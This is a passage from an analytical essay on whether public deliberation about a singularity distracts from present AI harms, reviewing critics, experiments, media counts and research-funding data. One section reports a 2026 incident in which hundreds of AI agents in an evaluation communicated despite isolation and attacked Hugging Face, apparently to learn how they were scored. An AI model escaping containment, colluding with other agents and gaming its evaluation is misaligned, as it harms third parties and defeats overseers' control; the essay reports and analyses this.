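The public might also influence AI through the companies that design it. Some write a "constitution", a document setting out the values they want a model to follow. Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered 1,000 people to draft one based on the public's principles. Anthis and colleagues cite this line of work as a way to train models on the values of a chosen population. It also resembles the mechanism Chalmers had in mind when he suggested that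 early systems might pass their values on to their successors. It is unknown whether values would survive an intelligence explosion, and principles that suit a chatbot may be a poor guide for a system far more intelligent than its makers.

In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes giving citizens more than an advisory role. A hundred randomly selected Americans would study AI for three months and then choose three constitutions from those submitted by companies, researchers and members of the public. Companies that wanted certain federal contracts would have to train models on one of the three, so the group would influence models without forbidding anything.

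Frazier's plan and Landemore's assembly have opposite weaknesses. Frazier's American council would have influence because the government would act on its choices, but experts in government and industry would prepare its training material, which raises the problem of framing again. A global assembly independent of companies and states would be harder to steer, but no company or state would have to listen to it.

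For now, the evidence supports premise 3 only in a weak form. Panels can change their members' views, and citizens could plausibly influence laws and the values of AI systems, but there is no good measure of how much difference panels make. To measure this, an organiser could ask officials or developers to record their plans before a panel meets and to explain afterwards what they changed and why.

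## The objection that speculative futures distract from present harms

A citizens' panel on the singularity uses weekends, money and newspaper space that could have gone to other subjects. Many critics think this would hurt the people AI systems already harm. If they are right, premise 6 may be false even if the other five are true.

### The critics' case

Crawford and Calo (2016) made this objection after helping to organise four White House workshops on the future of AI. They thought that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the systems already in use. Hospitals, courts, banks and police forces relied on AI, but there was no agreed method for assessing how it affected people over time.

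Crawford and Calo give the example of a model that predicted which hospital patients would develop complications from pneumonia. It usually worked well, but it told doctors to send patients with asthma home, although their risk was high. The model had learned from the records of people who needed further care, and patients with asthma rarely appeared in them because the hospital had always sent such patients straight to intensive care. Crawford and Calo also describe maps that Chicago used to identify people likely to be involved in a shooting. A study found that the maps made the police more likely to target certain people but did not reduce crime.

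In both cases the harm was already happening, and investigators could trace it to how an institution worked and act on it. Nobody can yet do that for a singularity. Crawford and Calo also wanted changes before AI became a deeper part of everyday life. This applies Collingridge's reason for acting early to technology that already exists.

The objection became much more prominent in 2023. In May, after Geoffrey Hinton warned about the dangers of advanced AI, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023) urged people to concentrate on today's problems and to recognise science fiction presented as science. Later that month, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) objected that a global priority must be urgent as well as important, and questioned whether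 this risk was as pressing as the war in Ukraine or climate change.

In June, an editorial in *Nature* called on people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encouraged investment and weakened the case for regulation. Price replied with his principle that worse disasters deserve attention at lower probabilities, and asked why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. BioEdge's *Artificial concerns?* describes an earlier *Nature* editorial that defended the worries of Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking as legitimate.

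The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna listed AI's present harms in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. These harms include wrongful arrests, fake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that cheats workers of their wages.

Critics have recently paid more attention to what companies are trying to build. In *Frugal AI* (2026), Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, says that companies steal data, damage the environment and exploit workers because they want to create a "machine god", one giant model that does everything. In her view, this ambition also produces worse tools. For example, doctors use Whisper, an OpenAI model, to transcribe their notes on patients, and it has made up whole passages, which she says older speech-recognition systems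 did not do.

The same ambition can crowd out smaller projects. When Meta announced a model that would translate 200 languages, 55 of them African, potential investors told small organisations working on African languages to close. Gebru mainly objects to trying to build a machine god, and public discussion could help her case. A panel on whether anyone should pursue superintelligence could hear her argument for small, specialised models and might agree with it.

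In their podcast episode *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole*, Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised a panel on the existential threat of AI that Senator Bernie Sanders had held the week before. They were frustrated that he mentioned data centres and workers only in passing. Their guest, the researcher Nathalie Maréchal, objected to the speakers' comparison of AI with nuclear weapons. She said that nobody talks as if bombs made their own decisions, but people who fear superintelligence blame the machine and leave out those who build it, sell it and profit from it.

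Bender also said she thinks superintelligence will never arrive. Anyone who is sure of that already rejects premise 1 and doesn't need the distraction objection. People who think a singularity is possible can make a milder version of the objection. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) takes long-term risks seriously but objects to the "outsized attention" that superintelligence receives while existing models urgently need governance. That position allows some discussion of a singularity and disputes only how much.

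### Four claims in one objection

Critics often run together four claims that need different evidence, and any one of them could be true without the others.

Some argue that attention is limited, so people who think about a singularity think less about present harms. This is true only if the total attention people give to AI is roughly fixed. Suppose a newspaper prints 100 articles a month about AI, 10 on superintelligence and 90 on present harms. If the share on superintelligence rises to 30% and the total stays the same, present harms lose 20 articles. If the total also rises to 129, present harms still get about 90, and the extra articles on superintelligence replace sport or celebrity news.

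It isn't obvious that speculation about AI's future competes for attention specifically with discussion of its present harms. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that "AI" does not refer to a coherent set of technologies. If so, there is no special reason for a discussion of superintelligence to displace one about welfare software rather than one about pandemics.

*Expert views about missing AI narratives* (Chubb, Reed and Cowling, 2022) reports interviews with 25 scholars, who thought the dominant stories about AI, including those about superintelligence, distract and mislead the public. They wanted more stories about ordinary uses, such as caring for the elderly. The interviews are evidence of what experts believe about public attention, but finding out where it actually goes would require measuring it.

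Money and legislative time have harder limits. A committee with one free afternoon before a recess can't hold two hearings in it, and a foundation can't spend the same grant twice. This scarcity supports the objection when work on speculative futures and work on present harms draw on the same fixed budget or calendar. Crawford and Calo asked governments, foundations and companies to invest much more in studying the social effects of AI. A citizens' assembly on the singularity would compete with that research if one foundation were choosing between them, but not if the money would otherwise have gone to something unrelated, such as a bridge.

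The objection's moral claim is that people whom AI harms now deserve help more than people whom it might harm later. Belshaw's *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism* quotes a version of this claim from Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal. She says that low-paid workers, Black people, women and disabled people, among others, are already at risk, and that waiting for a threat that also endangers "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the harm to everyone else doesn't matter until then.

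Several principles might support the moral claim. One is that harms that are certain matter more than uncertain ones, but expected-value calculations already give unlikely harms less weight. Another is that identifiable victims matter more than unknown ones. That is doubtful, because a council that knows a bridge is unsafe should repair it even though nobody can name the people a collapse would hurt.

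Justice is a better basis for the objection. A driver who has knocked someone down must stop and help, even if he was on his way to do something more valuable. Similarly, a government whose software has wrongly refused people benefits owes them a remedy, whatever else it could do with the money. But this duty falls mainly on those responsible for the harm, and it doesn't require every citizen or foundation to give up other subjects. The harm from a singularity is hypothetical, but if one came within a few decades, most of its possible victims would be people alive today, including many of those Whittaker mentions.

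The remaining claim is that talk of future AI serves the companies that build it. This supports the objection only if the talk brings them investment, prestige or lighter regulation they wouldn't otherwise have had, and the people those companies harm lose as a result. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) gives an example of how companies might benefit. In a document about GPT-4, OpenAI included an alarming story about the model but left out the testers' prompts and interventions. The writer Yuval Noah Harari and others repeated the story, which the magazine's writer considers better advertising than money can buy.

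Horgan reports in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* that Bender and Hanna, in their book *The AI Con*, treat predictions of doom as another form of hype, because such predictions also credit AI with extraordinary powers and cast its makers as heroes. In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport calls making these predictions "doom trolling". As a computer scientist, he says that companies could develop very useful products without any fear of endangering humanity.

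However, warnings are an odd way to sell a product. As Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) observes, people who hear that the next systems may be vastly more powerful ask why the company is racing to build them. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* similarly argues that if the executives who signed the 2023 statement believed their current systems or immediate successors might kill everyone, they should have shut down their data centres at once. An executive could reply that a less careful rival would carry on, though that answer also serves the executive's own interests.

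Axios describes Anthropic employees who watch the technology improve every day and believe the danger is real, so some of the warnings are probably sincere. A company's interests are a good reason to trust its claims less and ask for independent evidence, but they don't show that a warning is false, since a company can profit from saying something true.

### Dennett, McDermott and Chalmers

The simplest version of the objection is that other subjects are more important. Dennett, in a commentary on Chalmers reproduced in part on the website AirVectors, called thinking about the singularity "a singularly imprudent pastime". He thought it drew attention away from people's dependence on the internet, and asked how many governments and companies had a plan for an internet crash. McDermott gave priority to environmental catastrophe, followed by nuclear war. Dennett was still dismissive three years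 later in his 2015 essay *The Singularity—an Urban Legend?*, where he compared the idea to a rumour that combines a little scientific plausibility with a frightening ending.

Dennett and McDermott were comparing one possible disaster with another, not simply putting present harms ahead of speculative ones. People already depended on the internet in 2012, but the crash Dennett had in mind had not happened, and neither had a nuclear war.

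Chalmers answered that a subject can be less important than another without being unimportant. He is right, and his hundred thinkers would hardly have reduced the effort spent on other subjects. But his reply answers the objection only if there is enough time and money for every important subject to get some. Otherwise, a subject that deserves attention may still rank too low to get any.

Suppose a parliamentary committee can hold nine hearings on AI. The most useful evidence on present harms comes out early, so the first hearing on them is worth 100 units, the second 50, the third 33 and so on, down to about 11 for the ninth. If one hearing on the singularity is worth 12 units, the committee should hold it and give the other eight to present harms. If it is worth only 10, all nine should go to present harms, although the singularity would still be worth discussing if the committee had more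 time.

The example also shows why critics can't establish their objection just by proving that present harms matter more. In it, a first hearing on present harms is worth more than eight times as much as one on the singularity, but a ninth hearing on present harms adds so little that one on the singularity can still be justified.

Sanders complained that the US Senate had never seriously discussed existential risk. Bender and Hanna respond that one of the nine AI Insight Forums organised by Senator Chuck Schumer was entirely about it. Whether one session in nine was too many depends on what the senators learned. Hanna says the participants had to give their "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the chance of disaster. Such estimates are so unreliable that there were probably better uses of the time.

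Sanders's record is mixed evidence for the distraction objection. A few weeks before his panel, he held a press conference with union leaders about AI and work. Maréchal attended it and was impressed, apart from a few remarks about doom. Sanders therefore gave time to both subjects, though he might have done more for workers if he had never become interested in superintelligence.

### The argument premise by premise

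Swoboda and colleagues turn the distraction objection into an argument with two premises. The first is that talk of existential risk from AI has four effects:

- It increases hype and investment in AI.
- It lets technology executives dominate discussion of AI policy while they argue for self-regulation.
- It lets AI companies direct public discussion towards future risks.
- It leads politicians to concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

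The other premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from the harms AI causes today.

Swoboda and colleagues agree that investment has soared, with funding for generative AI rising nearly eightfold from its 2022 level to $25.2 billion. But they know of no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase. ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have both attracted investors and alarmed people. Greater investment could also pay for work on present harms.

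Executives are prominent in the debate, but academics, politicians and charities also signed the 2023 statement. Executives in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, also had great influence over policy, though they usually played down the dangers. Swoboda and colleagues therefore attribute executives' influence to the wealth and power they already had.

Swoboda and colleagues argue that companies do not consistently direct discussion towards the future. They cite Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, who in 2024 called biased and historically inaccurate images from the company's Gemini model "unacceptable". Google withdrew the feature for more testing. The same year, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to stop staff from telling regulators about safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues think this looks more like an attempt to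 suppress discussion of every kind of harm than to direct it towards the future. They add that frightening people would be risky for a company because it could lead to more regulation.

The main example offered for politicians is Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, who signed several bills on present problems such as deepfakes (realistic faked images and recordings) and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI also dealt with bias, fraud and job losses.

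They dispute the other premise by arguing that attention and resources are not always zero-sum, because concern about extinction can also lead people to examine other risks. They accept that some trade-offs may exist but conclude that the claims behind the distraction argument are "largely unsupported".

This verdict is fair about the alleged causes, but the reconstruction requires critics to show more than they need to. It combines four effects in one premise, while a critic needs only one of them. For example, talk of extinction could take up legislators' time without attracting any investment. A lack of evidence that the talk has an effect is also weaker than evidence that it has none.

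Risto Uuk, one of the paper's seven authors, works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers that critics call a distraction. Anyone who discounts a company's warnings because of its interests should apply the same standard to this paper, and to critics such as Bender and Hanna, who have a book to sell. Readers can check the paper's examples for themselves.

Some of the examples are out of date. Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so it no longer shows that the American government is addressing present harms. But he objected to it as a burden on innovation. Present harms lost their place in federal policy because the government wanted less regulation, not because it had turned its attention to superintelligence.

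Newsom's veto is also out of date. In September 2025 he signed a law that requires developers of the largest models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. About two weeks later, he signed another on safeguards for companion chatbots. He also vetoed a bill to limit employers' use of software to discipline and dismiss workers, saying its rules were too broad. California passed laws on both kinds of risk in the same year, as Swoboda and colleagues would expect, and the workers' bill failed because of the requirements it would have placed on business.

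Even in 2024, the veto was weaker evidence than they suggest. Legislators, companies and campaigners had spent months on a bill that never became law, and they could have spent some of that time on other bills.

Events have most weakened the claim that companies do not direct discussion towards the future. In June 2026 Anthropic said it would be good for the world to be able to slow or pause development of the most advanced AI. A commentator for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute dismissed such statements as a way to "manufacture public trust". Three months later, Anthropic's head published his essay on pacing the development of frontier AI. Politicians have changed their emphasis too, as the American dialogue with China on "super intelligence" shows.

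Two of the four alleged effects are therefore more plausible now than in 2024. It is unclear whether talk of extinction caused the change, because AI has also become more capable, and OpenAI's pauses in 2026 were a response to what its existing systems had done.

### Can the same work serve both?

Several writers argue that dividing near-term from long-term risks is a mistake. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh made this case in 2019, warning in a sentence Price quotes that future decisions "might be heavily constrained by decisions made now". For example, a government that lets companies deploy welfare software without outside checks may find it harder to impose checks on much more powerful systems later. Price thinks that planning for both kinds of risk together would waste fewer resources than leaving each to separate specialists.

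Carina Prunkl and Jess Whittlestone argued in 2020 that "near-term" and "long-term" mix up four questions. People may disagree about whether to study present or more advanced systems, immediate or distant effects, well-understood or uncertain effects, and harms of every size or only extreme ones. Face recognition is a present technology, but it could change the relationship between citizens and the police for generations. Prunkl also co-wrote a later paper that found the distraction argument unsupported.

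These distinctions help critics say exactly what they object to. Someone who objects to discussing a singularity because it is uncertain may still be willing to discuss the distant effects of face recognition. But a foundation that prefers to address present, certain harms must still choose how to spend its budget, because a singularity combines advanced systems, lasting effects, great uncertainty and extreme stakes.

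Henrik Skaug Sætra and John Danaher (2023) recommend separating disagreements about how serious each risk is from the surrounding politics. This would remove some needless hostility, such as that caused by assuming that everyone who worries about superintelligence works for a technology company. But people who stopped questioning each other's motives could still want the same grant for different purposes.

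A more ambitious proposal is to find work that reduces both present harms and future risks. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan argue that addressing AI's current problems could help prevent extinction. Outside audits and mandatory incident reporting are good candidates, because inspectors who learn to find bias in today's systems might also notice more dangerous behaviour.

Some critics go further and say there is little need to study superintelligence separately. They argue that AI becomes dangerous only through human failings such as recklessness, greed and poor oversight. They add that people already have good reasons to correct those failings, and that doing so would also deal with the existential risk. Swoboda and colleagues call this the argument from human frailty.

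Swoboda and colleagues reply that researchers might each act sensibly and still create a danger if someone later combined their work. A defender could call combining it careless, but if every possible disaster counts as human failing, people learn very little from the advice to correct human failings. They would still have to study particular disasters to find out which failings matter most. It may also be impossible to correct those failings well enough, and with superintelligence there might be no second chance.

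The two kinds of work sometimes require entirely different measures. Rules that apply only to models trained with enormous computing power might catch a system capable of designing its successor, but they would miss a small program that wrongly denies people benefits. Newsom similarly objected, when he vetoed the 2024 bill, that it overlooked smaller, specialised models. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased and abusive material from training data, which may be a priority for someone concerned with present harms but do little to prevent a catastrophe.

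The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh connects the two kinds of risk differently. She distinguishes a decisive catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from one that builds up gradually. In the gradual version, manipulation, surveillance, economic disruption and loss of trust weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it could once have survived. Present harms are then the early stages of an existential risk, which is a strong reason to take them more seriously. But gradual collapse does not require machines that design better machines, so someone convinced by Kasirzadeh might reasonably want citizens to discuss it now and leave the singularity for later.

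### What still counts as speculative

The distraction objection depends on a distinction between present and speculative harms, and an incident in July 2026 made some harms that had seemed speculative present. During a cybersecurity evaluation, AI agents from OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages when they should have been isolated, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the evaluation was scoring them.

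The attack was a present harm in the ordinary sense, because AI systems attacked a real company that had not agreed to take part in the test. A year earlier, a critic could have called such an attack science fiction. Two months before it happened, Bender had described AI agents as text generators connected to other software so that they could take "random actions" in the world. Hundreds of agents worked together in the attack, which makes it hard to describe as random.

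However, the incident supports what she, Hanna and Maréchal said about responsibility. People at OpenAI had chosen the test, built the agents and failed to isolate them properly. Describing the incident only as an escape by the agents would leave out the decisions a regulator could do something about.

The incident is also not evidence that an intelligence explosion has begun. The agents did not design better successors, and OpenAI was later able to contain them. Inferring from this attack that a machine nobody could ever stop is coming would be what Nordmann calls foreshortening the conditional, or treating a merely possible future as if it were inevitable. AI agents have now acted together against their developers' intentions, but a system that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence is still speculative.

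Organisers of a public discussion could start with the attack, which gives participants records to examine and people to question. The attack is itself a present harm, so discussing it would not distract from present harms in general. But it could take time from people whom a court's or hospital's software has treated unfairly, and who may have been waiting much longer for a hearing.

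## What studies show about attention to future and present risks

Critics who call talk of superintelligence a distraction are making a causal claim, so evidence can support or undermine it. This claim, the distraction hypothesis, concerns resources as well as attention, as Swoboda and colleagues note. It therefore makes predictions about institutions as well as individuals.

If attention to the risk of extinction from AI reduces individuals' concern about its present harms, people who have just read about extinction should worry less about biased software than people who haven't. If the same effect occurs in the press and politics, present harms should get fewer articles and hearings as extinction gets more. If it occurs in budgets and laws, work on present harms should lose grants, and legislators should do less about those harms. Any of these effects could occur without the others. For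 example, voters might keep worrying about both while a foundation moved its money from present harms to extinction risk.

### Three experiments on concern

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the prediction about individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024, each with different participants, and registered their hypotheses in advance. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

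Each experiment had four main groups. One read five headlines, with short introductory texts, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about AI's immediate harms, and a third about its benefits. The control group read nothing. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely they thought AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" a problem. Because this question might mix up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, Hoes and Gilardi asked separately in the second study about likelihood within ten years and impact if the harm occurred. The third study used all three measures. The table gives the effect of reading the existential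 headlines. The P values are corrected for testing many hypotheses, and a low value means that chance is an unlikely explanation.

| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Change in rating | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
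| Capability to cause immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability to cause immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

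The headlines made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe. Only one of the seven results for immediate risks is negative, whereas all seven should be if the headlines had also distracted people from present harms. In the first study, people who read about extinction became more worried about what AI could do now.

The exception is the rated impact of immediate harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The adjusted P value was 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05, but that is no reason to ignore the result. The drop is also plausible, since a biased hiring program may seem less serious to someone who has just read about the end of humanity.

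Study 3 did not replicate the fall. The rating rose by 0.11 points (unadjusted P = 0.45), which implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.18 to +0.40. Study 3 is therefore strong evidence against a fall as large as 0.42 but compatible with one of 0.1. The studies also differed in ways that might matter. In Study 2, half the participants were British, and every participant rated only one statement about immediate risks. In Study 3, all the participants were American and rated every statement.

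The article's title is therefore a little too confident, as is the statement in its introduction that warnings about extinction do not distract people from immediate harms. When reporting their results, Hoes and Gilardi claim only that they found no consistent evidence of systematic distraction, and in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments give clearer evidence of which risks people take more seriously. In Study 3, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

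Participants read five headlines once, whereas someone who follows the news may hear about superintelligence every week for years. The researchers recruited them through an online platform and balanced the samples for gender and ideology, but people who sign up for paid surveys may not resemble everyone else. The ratings also measure what people say concerns them, not what they read, donate to or vote for.

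The form of the questions also matters, because participants could give both kinds of risk a nine without having to choose between them. Being asked about present harms also reminded participants of them, whereas someone reading a newspaper story about superintelligence gets no such reminder. The experiments show that warnings about extinction don't readily change people's opinion of present harms, but people might still think about those harms less often.

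Later commentators differ over how much the result shows. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, takes it as evidence against a simple version of the distraction hypothesis about individuals, but leaves open the effects on political agendas, funding and regulation. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* concludes that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", but an experiment on individual concern cannot establish that much. The only replication so far seems to be the researchers' own third study.

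A longer event can change opinions much more than a few headlines. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk that included a two-sided conversation. Their median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, and 96% said afterwards that the risk should be a global priority. People who had known least about the subject changed their estimates most. People who choose to attend such a talk are unusual, and the results don't show whether they came to care less about present harms. But the results suggest that a study of distraction should look at events like this one as well as headlines.

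### Is there a finite pool of worry?

Psychologists have studied a similar question about climate change. The "finite pool of worry", which *Credible Threat* also calls a "worry budget", is the idea that people can worry only so much, so concern about a new threat reduces concern about older ones. It predicts that people will worry less about the climate during a recession or a pandemic.

The COVID-19 pandemic let researchers test whether people have a finite pool of worry. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 UK residents in April 2019 and June 2020. They found little evidence that concern about climate change had fallen, and respondents considered it a bigger threat than COVID-19. Yet *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* describes the evidence for a finite pool as mixed, citing other studies in which people worried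 less about the climate during the pandemic, discussed it less online and paid less attention to news about it.

Part of the disagreement may come from measuring different things. A father whose children are at home because their school has closed may still think climate change is as serious as ever but stop reading about it, because his time for reading is limited. If the same is true of AI, the opinions Hoes and Gilardi measured were less likely to change than the amount of attention people gave to the subject.

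The climate studies also concern an immediate threat, the pandemic, that might have displaced a more distant one, while critics of speculation about AI fear that a distant threat will displace immediate ones. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* suggests that pressing daily concerns may dilute anxiety about the climate, especially among people facing severe difficulties. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025), a study of climate concern in wartime Ukraine, contrasts threats by how immediate, tangible and personally significant they are. Someone who has lost her benefits because of faulty software has a problem that is all three, and an article about superintelligence is unlikely to make her forget it. People whom AI has not yet harmed may be easier to distract, and they include most of the officials and donors who could help her.

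### Which warnings people find compelling

Unlike Hoes and Gilardi's questionnaire, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) made people choose between warnings about AI. The study tested campaign messages to find out which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. In October 2025, 1,063 Americans were shown 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and the least compelling of four messages each time.

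Messages about jobs did best, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk did worst. Existential risk ranked last or second to last of the six themes in most demographic groups, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

These results only partly fit the common description of them as a preference for nearer harms. Messages about inequality and mental health, which are present concerns, also did poorly, while messages about weapons of mass destruction had modest success. Mental health would have scored about average without one unpopular message about a chatbot therapist. Each theme had only three messages, so a single badly written one can make a large difference. Fear of losing a job to AI is also partly a fear about the future. The successful themes seem to be those that people could most easily connect with their own families and work.

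The researchers have an interest in the result, since they work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and Blue State, and say openly that they want to mobilise the public to demand policies against AI's risks, including extinction. Campaigners have good reason to find out which messages work, and this finding counts against the kind of warning that they say first moved people like them to act. But the researchers are recommending a strategy, and they measured which messages people found compelling without checking whether anyone then signed or wrote anything.

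Warnings about extinction probably don't take much of the public's attention from present harms, since few people seem interested in them. Trippenbach and colleagues report that searches for "AI extinction" remained extremely low even after the 2023 statement. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news stories about a present harm, suicides connected with chatbots, brought the subject to people's attention. The lack of interest in extinction is also a problem for anyone organising deliberation on the singularity, because an open meeting may attract only people who are already interested.

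### Competition for a place on the agenda

Newspapers and parliaments have less room for new subjects than individuals do. Zhu (1992) argued in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction* that issues compete in a zero-sum game because the public agenda has a limited "carrying capacity". He tested a mathematical model of this process on three issues and found mutual competition but also one-way attraction.

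Targets of blame can also compete for attention within a single story. After the Sewol ferry disaster in South Korea in 2014, the press and the public mainly blamed the government and the ferry's owner. Over the next four months, as attention to the owner rose, attention to the government tended to fall in online news, in blogs and on Twitter, whatever the outlet's political leaning. Maréchal made a similar complaint about people who fear superintelligence. A story about a dangerous machine might increase concern about AI in general while reducing scrutiny of the people responsible for it, and a survey that measures only concern would not detect the reduced scrutiny.

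There is no sign that extinction has come to dominate news about AI. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 16,312 English-language articles about AI's negative effects that outlets in 27 countries published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could mention several risks.

| Kind of risk | Share of articles |
|---|---|
| Societal, such as job losses and political deception | 50.6% |
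| Legal and rights-related, such as privacy loss and discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive, such as over-reliance on AI | 14.2% |
| Content safety, such as abusive images | 8.3% |
| Existential | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Coverage of existential risk was a little more common in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) finds that journalists emphasize tangible social harms more than researchers do.

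Allaham and colleagues used a language model to sort the articles, and it put about 15% of a test sample of harms into a clearly wrong category. Even a large error would leave existential risk with far less coverage than societal harms. However, the shares of coverage are averages for the whole period, so they can't show whether growing coverage of one subject reduced coverage of another. A critic could point out that existential risk received almost four times as much coverage as AI's environmental damage, which is already happening.

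Internet searches from 2023 allow a rough comparison of attention before and after that spring, when an open letter, Hinton's warnings and the statement on extinction all made news. People then searched more often for "AI ethics", "algorithmic bias" and "copyright" than they had in the months after ChatGPT's release, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell. Whittaker, Narayanan and Bender, who all criticise talk of extinction, gained Twitter followers unusually quickly around the same time, perhaps because journalists covering the warnings also wanted to quote someone who disagreed.

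However, general interest in AI was growing quickly and could have increased all these searches by itself. A simple statistical model that accounts for this growth gives a less clear result. It detects no effect of searches about existential risk on searches for ten of 14 topics, organisations and critics. Searches about existential risk were associated with less interest in copyright and AI ethics, but with more interest in Bender and the Algorithmic Justice League, an organisation that campaigns against biased AI. The model assumes that nothing else influenced both kinds of search, which is unlikely, so these data are only suggestive.

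Critics have better evidence from international meetings. At the UK government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The fourth had to cover democracy, human rights, civil rights, fairness and equality. The organisers said they did not mean to minimise present harms, which they thought existing international and national processes could address better. This was a reasonable division of work if those processes had enough time and authority.

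Domínguez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models*, doubt that the division works so well. They describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mainly hypothetical issues that some of the most influential international initiatives discuss. They attribute the gap to private interests, geopolitics and unequal power. If they are right about the causes, those initiatives might have neglected present harms even without any mention of extinction.

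### Research, grants and laws

The best data on research attention come from critics of AI safety, the field that studies how to align, interpret and secure highly capable systems. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of each year's papers. Papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy, rose from 318 to 1,213 over the same period, and Silva and Oduro conclude that safety has overtaken ethics.

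Although safety overtook ethics, the share of papers on ethics still rose, from 4.6% in 2020 to 6.0% in 2025, while the conferences almost tripled in size. Together, safety and ethics grew from about 5% of papers to about 12%, so the share they gained came from other AI research. At the seven mainstream technical conferences, the share of papers on ethics fell to 4.2%, although the number of papers there more than doubled. These figures can't show whether ethics would have grown faster if safety had not become so popular.

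Most safety research is about existing AI systems rather than a speculative future. Nearly three-quarters of the safety papers study how models work, attack them to find weaknesses, or train them to behave as intended. Only 28 of the 2,182 papers are about subjects such as deception by AI systems, dangerous capabilities and biological risk.

Silva and Oduro have stronger evidence that safety researchers rarely study harm to particular groups of people. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight safety abstracts mention race and none names Black communities, although a paper may discuss race without mentioning it in the abstract. Part of the difference between safety and ethics abstracts comes from the classification, which normally counted work on social bias as ethics. Silva and Oduro foresaw this problem and also recorded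 each abstract's vocabulary separately from its category. Of the 254 papers that focused on race, only three described racial harm as a matter of safety. The label matters if governments and companies give money and authority to whatever counts as safety.

Company rules follow a similar pattern. Silva and Oduro observe that most leading developers' safety frameworks require action when a model might help make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, or might escape control, but not when it treats racial groups unequally. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Someone worried about distraction could reasonably ask other companies to follow these two without asking anyone to stop discussing advanced AI.

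Data on funding are much scarcer. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 for five years. In August 2023, after the warnings about extinction, it gave the group $1.33 million for three years, almost four times as much per year. The foundation's support for Gebru's institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms.

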